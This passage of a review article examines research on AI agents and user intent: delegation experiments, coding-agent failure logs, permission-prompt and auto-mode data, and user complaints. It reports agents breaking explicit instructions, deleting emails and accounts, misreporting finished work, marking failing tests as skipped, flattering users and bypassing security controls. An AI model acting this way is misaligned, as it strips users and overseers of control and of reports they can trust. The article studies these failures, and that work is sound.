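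Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The *Advisor* recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The *Coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted.
- The *Delegate* chose and made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, so even the Delegate took over only one move at a time. At the end, they said which kind of help they would want if they played again. The table compares their answers with the groups' total gains as a share of the maximum possible. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the maximum.

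| Help available | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's gains compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | (comparison) |

Of the three kinds of help tested, only the Delegate had a statistically significant benefit to groups, and it was not significant after correction for testing all three (p = 0.033 before correction, 0.10 after). Zhu and colleagues call the benefit suggestive in their detailed results but significant in their summary. The comparison also relies on groups from an earlier study, which may have differed in ways the researchers could not check.

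### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call a *human filter*. The model's offers were good, but the Advisor and the Coach let people decide whether to follow its advice, and they often weakened or ignored it. The Delegate did not allow such changes. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% changed their own offer after coaching. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their original decision 96% of the time after coaching.

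People clearly filtered the model's advice, but this filtering explains less of the difference in gains than Zhu and colleagues suggest. The table shows the average combined gain per completed swap for the two players who traded, in the game's units.

| Help available | Swaps proposed with AI help | Swaps proposed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 3.20 (158 swaps) | 2.68 (157 swaps) |
| Coach | 2.90 (157 swaps) | 2.75 (200 swaps) |
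| Delegate | 3.29 (160 swaps) | 3.11 (186 swaps) |

Even after people had edited its offers, the Advisor produced almost as many swaps as the Delegate, and they were almost as good. The swaps that players proposed on their own differed more. If these had been as good in Advisor games as in Delegate games, about 85% of the difference in average gain per swap would have disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bold offers improved everyone's bargaining, but the Advisor led to just as many good offers without the same effect. They acknowledge that skilled bargainers may instead have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was handing over the move completely. That would make unaided offers look better in Delegate games even if the Delegate improved no one's play.

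Another result fits the filter explanation poorly. In simulations where the model played all three seats, with no people to filter its moves, groups achieved 59.5% of the maximum. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 62%, although people used it for only about half of their offers. If removing people helped, the groups with no people should have done better. The difference is small and could be due to chance, as could much of the evidence here.

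The time limit also favoured the Delegate. Each proposal had a limit of 60 seconds, and the model took an average of 10.55 seconds to respond. Players using the Advisor or the Coach then had to read the advice and act on it in the remaining time, while the Delegate made the move itself. Pausing the clock while the model worked would have removed this advantage.

### When an override is not a mistake

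The players' preference for the Advisor doesn't look irrational, because they had little reason to think the Delegate would serve them better. The instructions deliberately didn't mention that the model was better at the game than most people. Each player's bonus depended on their own gains, not the group's, and the individual benefit of access to the Delegate was small and uncertain (2.8 points, p = 0.067). In Delegate games, players who never used it for an offer gained slightly more than those who did. The main conflict in the results is therefore partly between what individuals preferred and what was best for the group.

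The more basic limitation is that the researchers decided what counted as success. Because every chip had an assigned value, any change that lowered the total gain counted as a loss. But people in such games often propose swapping one chip for one chip because it seems fair. Zhu and colleagues recognise that this can build trust and cooperation in longer relationships, but a game of nine turns doesn't reward that.

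When a goal is the user's own, an override may be the best evidence of what they want. Suppose an agent negotiates with a manager's supplier and proposes the terms that would save the most money. The manager softens them because she has to work with the supplier again next year. The revised offer would score lower in euros, although it fits her intent better than the original.

People sometimes override the model for good reasons, but they also misread advice, distrust software or run out of time. After the game, an experiment could show players the model's offer beside their own version, with what each would have earned them, and ask which they would send now. Players who kept their version despite its lower payoff would be showing a preference the score had missed, while those who switched would be admitting a mistake.

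Assigned goals are still useful despite this limitation. Experiments that use them show that a form of control can prevent a capable system from delivering a result whose value everyone agrees on, but not that people would be better off giving up that control when part of the goal exists only in their heads.

### Doing the work, steering it or handing it over

Delegation can save the user's time. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared programmers' work with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that they guide as they write, and OpenHands, an agent that writes code on its own. Programmers who completed the task correctly spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time on it with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. Because these averages exclude everyone who got the task wrong, they don't show how much time users lose when an agent makes a mistake.

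Other results support keeping people involved. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with a person's help than alone. This is consistent with the bargaining result, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately built an agent that was better than people at the game, whereas an agent on the web may get stuck on a problem a person can easily fix.

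How much people delegate also depends heavily on who they are. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon and colleagues (2026) asked 73 students to complete 16 small tasks on a website, such as editing a post or deleting a user's account. One group used only ordinary menus and forms. A hybrid group could also ask a chat assistant to do the tasks, and an AI-first group was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

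| | Menus and forms only | Hybrid | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Average time per task | 48.2 seconds | 51.9 seconds | 46.6 seconds |
| Average clicks per task | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 |

The assistant reduced clicking, but the differences in time were well within chance. In the two groups with an assistant, differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used it (intraclass correlation 0.50). Some participants used it for many tasks and others hardly ever, even when told to rely on it. The kind of task made no reliable difference. People sent the assistant slightly more messages for deletions than for updates, although deletions are usually harder to undo.

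That half may be too high for everyday life. The tasks were all short, and the students had no personal stake in the records they were deleting, so they had little reason to treat one task differently from another. Someone who lets an assistant delete a test account might not let it delete family photographs. The researchers also counted only messages. They did not measure how careful each request was, or the students' satisfaction or trust.

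Still, differences this large make it hard to compare products. If one product attracts people who like to delegate and another attracts people who don't, their users will behave differently even if the designs work equally well. Randomly assigning people to designs avoids this problem, as does having each person try every design. Dizon and colleagues assigned students in rotation as they registered, which is close to random but not quite the same.

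### Planning first or acting at once

The experiment that comes closest to using people's own goals is small. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to make spreadsheets for themselves with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half made a household budget and a personal schedule. The others used data to choose a holiday and a film, and the choice of film had no answer key because it depended on what the participant wanted.

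Each person did one task in each of two modes. In Act Mode, the agent started work at once and the user corrected the result. In Plan Mode, the agent first asked questions and proposed a plan of up to seven steps, which the user could edit before telling it to begin. The comparison is therefore between delegating a task and then steering the agent, and specifying the task before delegating it.

People stated almost the same number of new requirements in both modes, averaging 6.5 in Plan Mode and 6.4 in Act Mode, but at different times. In Act Mode, 35% of the new requirements came after the agent had changed the spreadsheet. In Plan Mode only 10% did, and another 37% came in answer to the agent's questions. The questions seem to have led people to state requirements earlier rather than to state more of them. The counts can't show whether the requirements were the same in both modes.

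The two modes produced similar spreadsheets. Of the 24 participants, 19 said the Plan Mode spreadsheet was what they had been aiming for, and 20 said so of the Act Mode one. Plan Mode took slightly longer, 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8. Yet most participants preferred it and felt better able to steer it towards their goals.

Part of the appeal came from controls that people hardly used. Only two participants edited the plan directly, but 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange it. Fake sliders similarly made people slightly happier with a social media feed, but the plan controls worked, so users had more actual control whether or not they changed the plan. A comparison of finished spreadsheets doesn't show this advantage when the original plan was acceptable.

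Not everyone wanted to plan. The nine people who gave the most requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more, and those who kept refining their results in both modes were more neutral about Plan Mode. One said of Act Mode, "You can just change your mind on the fly."

The preference for Plan Mode should be interpreted with some caution. The introduction to Plan Mode included a demonstration of the new controls, which may have drawn attention to them. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel. The tasks took no more than 20 minutes, so a bad start took little time to repair. A plan might matter more in a job that runs for hours.

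Planning may help more when an agent can do something harmful. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but people's ability to correct such an action once it was visible did not improve as much. Chen and colleagues attribute successful intervention partly to users recognising when they need to make a decision. Permission requests make such moments hard to miss, yet participants in Yan's experiment still approved much of the overreach.

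### Comparisons nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have tested iterative steering, specification and delegation on the same task. Researchers have compared them in pairs, but usually in mixed forms. The programming study compared steering with delegation. The studies of picture questions and design forms compared specification with steering, though users could revise the results in both conditions.

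No experiment seems to have compared specification and delegation as separate alternatives. In the spreadsheet study, an agent did the work in both modes, and people could correct it in both. The experiment therefore can't show how writing full requirements for a system that only produces a result compares with giving a bare goal to an agent that chooses its own steps. Yan's standing rules are also a kind of specification, but they cover what an agent may do, not what it should produce.

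A trial of all three would have to measure how much work the AI does separately from who makes the important decisions, because *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge the two separately. The spreadsheet tasks would be a good starting point, since participants already know their own finances and tastes, but they would also need a step that is hard to undo. For example, if the agent could share the finished budget with the rest of the household, researchers could record whether the budget was right and whether its owner had a chance to stop it from being shared.

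## Logs of people working with deployed agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers set the goal or asked people about it. Logs of deployed products record people doing their own work, but people rarely state in them what they wanted. Researchers have to infer this, mainly from *pushback*, meaning a user's visible correction, complaint or interruption in response to what a system did. Most of this evidence comes from programming, where people adopted agents early and some developers publish their sessions alongside their code.

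### From a transcript to a failure of intent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted a failure only if the developer visibly objected to something. GPT-5.4 did most of the reading, in these steps:

1. A program puts the developer's messages and the agent's actions in order. It shortens long agent turns but keeps every word the developer wrote.
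2. The model reads the whole session, because an objection in message eight may make sense only beside an instruction in message three. For each failure, it describes what the developer wanted, what the agent did and how the developer reacted, and supports this with quotations. This step produced 29,896 records.
3. In a second pass, the model checks whether the quotations support each description. Only 16,118 records (53.9%) survived.
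4. The model labels each surviving episode by what went wrong, why, what damage it did and how it ended.

The second pass matters because the first found nearly twice as many failures as the evidence supported. In about two fifths of the rejected records, the developer had not complained, and the model was mostly giving its own opinion of how an agent should behave, such as that it should have asked first. The other rejected records relied on things the log didn't show. For example, the model might claim that the agent never edited a file when the edit could have happened outside the chat.

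Two experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be genuine failures. At that rate, about 1,100 of the 16,118 are not genuine failures. To look for missed failures, annotators rated the coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77. The model's labels were less reliable, matching the experts' labels 84% of the time for what went wrong, 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. The experts themselves agreed on the cause only 65% of the time before they discussed their answers.

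### A request to paginate

This method requires a lot of inference, as one episode shows. A developer working on a website of trending memes asked the agent, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the visitor moves down the page. The developer asked how to get to the next page, and the agent replied that scrolling already handled that.

The model classified this as misread intent caused by an underspecified request. It inferred that the developer had wanted page numbers or a "next" button, and used the follow-up question as evidence of a mismatch. It listed the effects as some confusion and rework, and the ending as unknown.

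This is a reasonable interpretation, but the developer never said that infinite scroll was wrong. They may have wanted buttons from the start, had no preference until they saw the page, or been content with scrolling once they understood it. All three are consistent with the same question. If the agent had asked whether they wanted separate pages or continuous scrolling, the log would probably contain the answer.

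### What went wrong and what it cost

The table gives each kind of failure as a share of all episodes. The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
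| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Agents broke constraints by, for example, asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to, or turning a small database change into a full migration. The category is supposed to cover only constraints the developer stated, but the paper's own example may not fit. A developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud settings destroyed existing user accounts. According to the record, the agent should have *inferred* that it must not do this again. Some of the 38.33% may therefore be cases of misread intent.

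The 10.20% includes cases such as a developer asking why one slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides' shape, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The figure understates overreach in the sense used here because unauthorised destructive commands can also count as broken constraints.

Misreporting weakens the fit between an agent's work and the user's intent. It also weakens the user's control, because someone who believes a false report has no reason to step in. One developer asked for a full check that a task was finished, and the agent reported that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got a database error.

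The logs show that something failed much more reliably than they show why. The largest cause, at 36.49%, is "instruction-following failure", meaning the agent didn't follow a clear instruction and nothing in the log explains it. In another 26.85% of episodes, the model could not determine a cause. Underspecified requests account for 15.36% of all episodes and 44.10% of those in which the agent misread the developer. A log alone can't show whether the agent would have succeeded if the developer had stated the full intent.

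Most failures (90.50%) only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Five of those episodes affected systems outside the project.

The ending was visible in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching closely. That may be true, but the result is partly due to how they counted episodes. They left out any in which the agent noticed and repaired its own mistake before anyone complained, so the 2.99% doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves.

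### Editors, command lines and the trend

Developers using an agent in a code editor tend to work in small steps, which is close to iterative steering. On the command line, they more often hand over a larger job, which is closer to delegation. The failures differ accordingly, with agents in editors more often writing faulty code and command-line agents more often breaking stated constraints. When command-line agents did damage, it affected systems outside the project in 7.82% of cases, compared with 1.60% in editors.

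The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the design may not be the cause. The sessions also came from two collections, but the main differences remained when Tang and colleagues looked at only the larger one.

Editors had more failures per developer message than the command line did (0.132 compared with 0.051). This doesn't show that delegation follows people's intent better, because a single command-line message may start a much longer piece of work, and a developer who isn't watching will notice less of what goes wrong. Failures per finished task would be a fairer comparison.

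The overall rate per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the fall may reflect the growing share of command-line sessions, which have a lower rate. Tang and colleagues checked the trends in each kind of failure separately for the two settings, but don't report the same check for the overall rate.

Broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of the remaining failures. Their share can grow even when their number falls. For example, if total failures fall from 100 to 60 and broken constraints fall from 30 to 25, broken constraints rise from 30% to 42% of failures. The increase in share was statistically significant in both settings for broken constraints. For misreporting, it was significant only when the settings were combined, so the evidence of a real change is weaker.

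### How much of the agent's code survives

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an agent's work people keep by linking sessions to *commits*, the versions of the code that developers save. Commits can show that a developer deleted an agent's work even if they didn't complain in the chat. The September 2026 version of the dataset has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. Tang and colleagues used 5,785 sessions from the same source, so the two studies are not independent.

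A program replays every edit the agent made, marks each line it wrote and checks which lines are in the commit. This gives two measures:

- **Coding efficiency** = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote
- **Code survival rate** = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines left after the agent's own rewrites

If an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 10 of them itself and the developer commits 60, the agent's coding efficiency is 60% and its survival rate is 60 ÷ 90 ≈ 67%. The actual figures were 59.4% and 65.4%. The first release, in April 2026, reported a coding efficiency of 44.3%, which some papers still cite. The new version has three times as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so the rise doesn't show that agents improved.

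Discarded code usually does not come back. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions and found that in 92 of them the deleted code did not reappear in any form. But some discarded code was useful before it was deleted, such as code the agent wrote to find a fault.

Code that survives isn't always what the developer wanted either. In *vibe coding* sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, efficiency was 65.0%, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. But vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work. Few developers want security weaknesses, so some of the higher efficiency probably comes from less careful checking, a possibility Baumann and colleagues acknowledge.

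Sessions that developers abandon entirely may be missing from the dataset. A model rated the recorded sessions at an average of 73.2 out of 100 for success. If 30% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 51.2.

### Pushback after half of turns

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. An earlier version gave 41% and 5%. The 45.7% is about nine times the 0.051 failures per message that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though the two datasets overlap.

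The difference comes mostly from what each study counts. Tang and colleagues look for breakdowns that materially held up the developer, and record each one once, however many complaints it provokes. Baumann and colleagues classify every message separately. Their definition of pushback includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", and reports that something still doesn't work, so four failed attempts to fix one bug could count as four instances.

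The classifier is a small model that agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. If all its errors went in the same direction, the true rate of pushback could be about 21 percentage points higher or lower. Its instructions also favour pushback in uncertain cases if the message contains words like "wrong" or "broken", but a developer might use the same words to report an old fault as a new task.

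Frequent pushback can accompany a good result, since 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 for success. The classifier would probably count all three of the manager's corrections to her board report, even though she had only just formed the preference behind the last one.

Complete changes of direction seem fairly rare. Another model labelled the user a "mind changer" in 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of other sessions. But it assigned only one label per session, so it would have missed most small changes like the manager's.

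### Approving actions and interrupting them

Anthropic can see far more Claude Code sessions than researchers who rely on public projects. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

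Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the company mentions other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the product required approval by default, so people who disliked the prompts had to learn to turn them off. The experienced group also excludes people who stopped using the product.

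In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if 97% were acceptable, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To detect carelessness, researchers need to know which actions people should have refused.

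In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people start to approve out of habit. Auto mode, an automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

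The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People who approved each action in Yan's permission experiment caught far more. But they saw only a few requests about familiar things such as purchases and messages, whereas a developer may see dozens of technical commands in a day.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers from 14 August. In October, it announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, and the same announcement promotes longer unattended runs and higher output. The planted commands are still good evidence that routine approval protects people poorly.

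They are weaker evidence that auto mode protects a user's intent. It mainly looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and changing the shape of someone's slides is none of these. The earlier post also tested auto mode on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The same ambiguity about what counts as permission led the manager's agent to email the board.

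Plans may be a better place for human review than individual actions. In Anthropic's usage data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of actions. Similarly, in SWE-chat, 14.7% of interruptions came right after the agent finished its plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of the agents' actions. People clearly respond more actively to plans, but it is less certain that they reject the right ones, since participants in the study by He and colleagues could not tell flawed plans from sound ones.

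### Whether an interruption shows control or failure

An interruption can mean that the agent went wrong, that the user was able to stop it, or both. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
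| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first group clearly suggests that the agent lacked or misunderstood something. Someone who interrupts because they have enough help may be satisfied.

Anthropic treats more frequent interruptions by experienced users as a sign of active oversight. It also reports as progress that the average number of interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Both interpretations may be right, so the number of interventions alone is a weak measure of how much control users have or how well the agent's work fits their intent.

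A better measure of control would record, for each interruption, whether the agent stopped before the action took effect, whether the user could undo what had already happened, and whether the agent's next steps followed the correction. If the manager had pressed stop one second after the email went out, the log would have counted an interruption, but she would have had no control over that email.

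Questions from the agent also help users keep control, but the sources disagree on how common they are relative to interruptions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude Code asking in only about 3% of turns. They appear to count only questions asked through a dedicated tool, which would exclude questions in the text of a reply. The two studies also covered different users and tasks.

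Researchers can also look at who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and attributed to users roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This suggests that people who delegate the steps usually keep control of the goal. However, one decision about how to do something, such as deleting a database, can matter more than many decisions about what to build.

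### Repairs and restarts in ordinary chat

Chatbot logs cover a wider range of tasks. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and chatbots establish a shared understanding, a process linguists call *grounding*. It uses real conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models, and from the logs of Microsoft's Bing Chat.

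A language model labelled each message. A *repair* directly corrects a misunderstanding ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"), and a *reformulation* puts the same request in other words. Repairs made up 18% of users' messages and reformulations 5%. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the tasks differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the chatbots.

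The chatbots rarely tried to prevent misunderstandings. They asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, while users did so in 6% of theirs. Instead, 45% of the chatbots' messages contained more than the user had reasonably asked for. Covering several possible meanings at once can save the user a question, but the user then has to find the part they wanted.

Misunderstandings and failures tended to follow earlier ones. On WildChat, the chance that a message signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% when the previous message had signalled one. This may mean that early misunderstandings cause later ones, but difficult requests and demanding users would produce the same pattern. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern across coding sessions, where a session had a failure 51.9% of the time if the previous session in the same project had one, compared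 with 33.6% otherwise.

Shaikh and colleagues also trained a model to predict from a user's message alone whether trouble would follow. It did only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is hard to predict partly because the same request can go well or badly depending on the reply and on how much the user minds.

The models in these logs are now old, and newer ones probably need fewer repairs from users. The most useful result for measurement is that 10.7% of WildChat sessions were *restarts*, in which the user opened a new conversation within 30 minutes to correct or reword an earlier request. Viewed alone, the abandoned conversation might seem to have ended well. Researchers can detect the failure only if the dataset links each user's conversations.

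### What silence can mean

A user who says nothing may be satisfied, may have given up or may not have noticed a mistake. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. They then replaced the chatbots' replies with ones from three newer models. Failures became much less common, but the vast majority of the remaining ones were still invisible.

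The 79% can't simply be added to a count of pushback, because someone other than the user judged that these interactions had failed. That judgement is safe enough when the failure is a wrong fact, but riskier when it concerns the user's intent. Tang and colleagues found that their model criticised agents for conduct no developer had objected to, so they excluded silent failures. Potts and Sudhof set out to find them. Excluding silent failures misses real ones, while looking for them can mistake an annotator's preferences for the user's.

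It is easier to detect that users have given up in some groups than in others. Anthropic looked at coding sessions that ran into trouble and counted those that failed without the agent writing any code. This happened in 19% of sessions with users it rated as novices, and in 5% to 7% of sessions with more knowledgeable users. If beginners give up where experts object, a count of objections will make the product look better for beginners than it is. But the comparison is partly circular, because the model-generated expertise ratings were based partly on whether the user corrected the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not observe real-world outcomes or ask users whether they got what they wanted.

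*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which also uses WildChat, argues that people who engage actively with a chatbot encounter more friction but succeed more often than those whose conversations run smoothly.

The total rate of misfit depends on two quantities that logs don't contain, how often pushback reflects a real misfit and how often silence hides one:

misfit rate = P(pushback) × P(misfit given pushback) + P(silence) × P(misfit given silence)

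The same log can be consistent with different rates of misfit between what users wanted and what the agent did. SWE-chat, for example, has a 45.7% pushback rate. Ignoring interruptions, if 60% of pushback reflects a misfit and 5% of cases without pushback also involve one, the overall misfit rate is 0.457 × 0.60 + 0.543 × 0.05 ≈ 30%. If those figures are 90% and 20%, the overall rate is about 52%.

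Developers could estimate both quantities by occasionally asking users, at random moments, whether the last result was what they wanted. They would need to ask after turns that drew no complaint as well as after those that did. Asking again a day later, once people had used the result, would catch some of the mistakes they had missed.

Even then, the answers would describe only the people in the sample. Public coding logs come from developers who choose to publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from the logging tool company's own project. These developers can usually read what the agent wrote and restore an earlier version. A manager who asks an agent to handle her email may not be able to do either, so she may object less often and lose more when something goes wrong.

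## What users report about intent and control

Users also describe their experiences directly, in public complaints, interviews and questionnaires. These reports depend on what users happened to see and what they remember, so they need as much checking as the logs do.

### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of the messages in which she ordered it to stop. The messages had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

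This single case shows that an agent can fail to keep to an explicit instruction, even one from an expert. The user's actual control depended on how far she was from her desk. The case also shows the limits of a trial run, because the agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to her larger, real one.

The case doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the inboxes that agents tidy without trouble, and a complaint from an alignment director spreads further than the same complaint from anyone else. It also doesn't establish the cause. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during "compaction", when an agent condenses its record of a long conversation to free up space. If her instruction disappeared at that point, the agent lost it rather than disregarded it, and storing such rules outside the conversation might prevent a repeat. The agent's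 full log could show whether this is what happened.

### Complaints on Reddit

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched for similar complaints in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them about programming, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for *delegation failures*, in which an agent departs from the way the user expected it to carry out a task. This definition includes cases where the agent still delivers the right result, but not cases where it simply tries to fix a bug and can't.

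The first set of categories came from 120 posts, and GPT-5.1 was used to look for missing ones. GPT-5.1 then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The final scheme has 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | A case from the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop tried to stop itself 294 times |
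| Not adhering to instructions or plans | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | An agent connected to Gmail said it couldn't send email |
| Misjudged autonomy | 15.7% | An agent asked only for advice began rewriting the text |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | An agent agreed eagerly with every criticism |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | An agent gave out customers' names and reservation times |
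| Passing a check without doing the task | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, an agent marked them to be skipped |

Adherence failures are the type most closely related to user intent. In about half of them (13.0% of all failures), the agent broke an explicit instruction about how to work, such as "ask before editing". In another 11.5%, it departed from the expected procedure, often from a plan the user had accepted. In the rest, it made a plan the user would not have wanted or kept to a plan after circumstances had changed.

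The autonomy group is the closest to overreach. Its largest categories are work outside the task (7.5%) and consequential actions taken without asking (4.2%). It also includes the opposite problem, agents that asked when they should have proceeded. Without those cases, the group's share falls to 14.4%.

The two groups overlap. Yue's agent broke an explicit instruction and also took a consequential action without asking. The agent that emailed the manager's board did only the second, because the manager had never told it to wait. Anyone using these figures to count losses of control would have to look in both groups.

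About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but neither this nor the other figures are failure rates, because people post for many reasons and nobody knows how many tasks the writers had delegated. The classifier also missed some failures. In a check of 95 posts, its precision was 0.95, meaning that nearly all the labels it assigned were correct, but its recall was 0.66, so it missed about a third of the labels that human readers had assigned.

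Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of the total in Mittal and colleagues' data, while failures to manage time and resources rose. In the coding sessions studied by Tang and colleagues, however, broken constraints made up a growing share of failures. The two studies count different kinds of failure, so these shares could move in opposite directions even if agents ignored instructions as often as before. Mittal and colleagues include agents that run on without making progress, for which Tang and colleagues have no category, and leave out faulty code, which Tang and colleagues include.

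### Recalling a failure and recognising one

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who use agents often, most of them in software engineering or research. They first asked each person to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and all the answers together covered just 14 of the 23 categories.

Each participant then read a short scenario for each of five categories of failure and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. This time, at least one participant reported experiencing each category.

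| Failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flattery or excessive apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Flattery and bypassed security controls are equally common on Reddit, but far more people had encountered flattery than bypassed controls. None of the 73 people had mentioned flattery unprompted.

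The researchers compared these orderings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. How many people recognised a failure had a correlation of −0.06 with how often people recalled it and 0.03 with the Reddit counts. With only 23 categories, the true correlations could be about 0.4 in either direction, but even that would be too weak for recall or Reddit counts to replace recognition.

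Recognition is an imperfect measure too. Mittal and colleagues asked whether a failure had ever happened, so one that everybody has met once would rank above one that half of users meet every day. People can't recognise a failure they never noticed, and a vivid example may lead some to say yes too readily. Including a few scenarios that participants' agents could not have produced would show how often people say yes wrongly. Even so, a survey whose only question is "Has an agent ever gone against your wishes?" will probably miss most of what people could report if they saw examples.

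Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the categories, failures they rated as more serious tended to be ones they expected to be harder to notice (correlation −0.61). If they are right, counting how often users push back will tend to miss the most serious failures.

But part of the correlation may come from who did the rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Rare failures had more raters without experience of them, which would make these failures look more serious and harder to notice. Repeating the analysis with only the experienced raters would test this, but it would need a larger survey because each category had so few of them.

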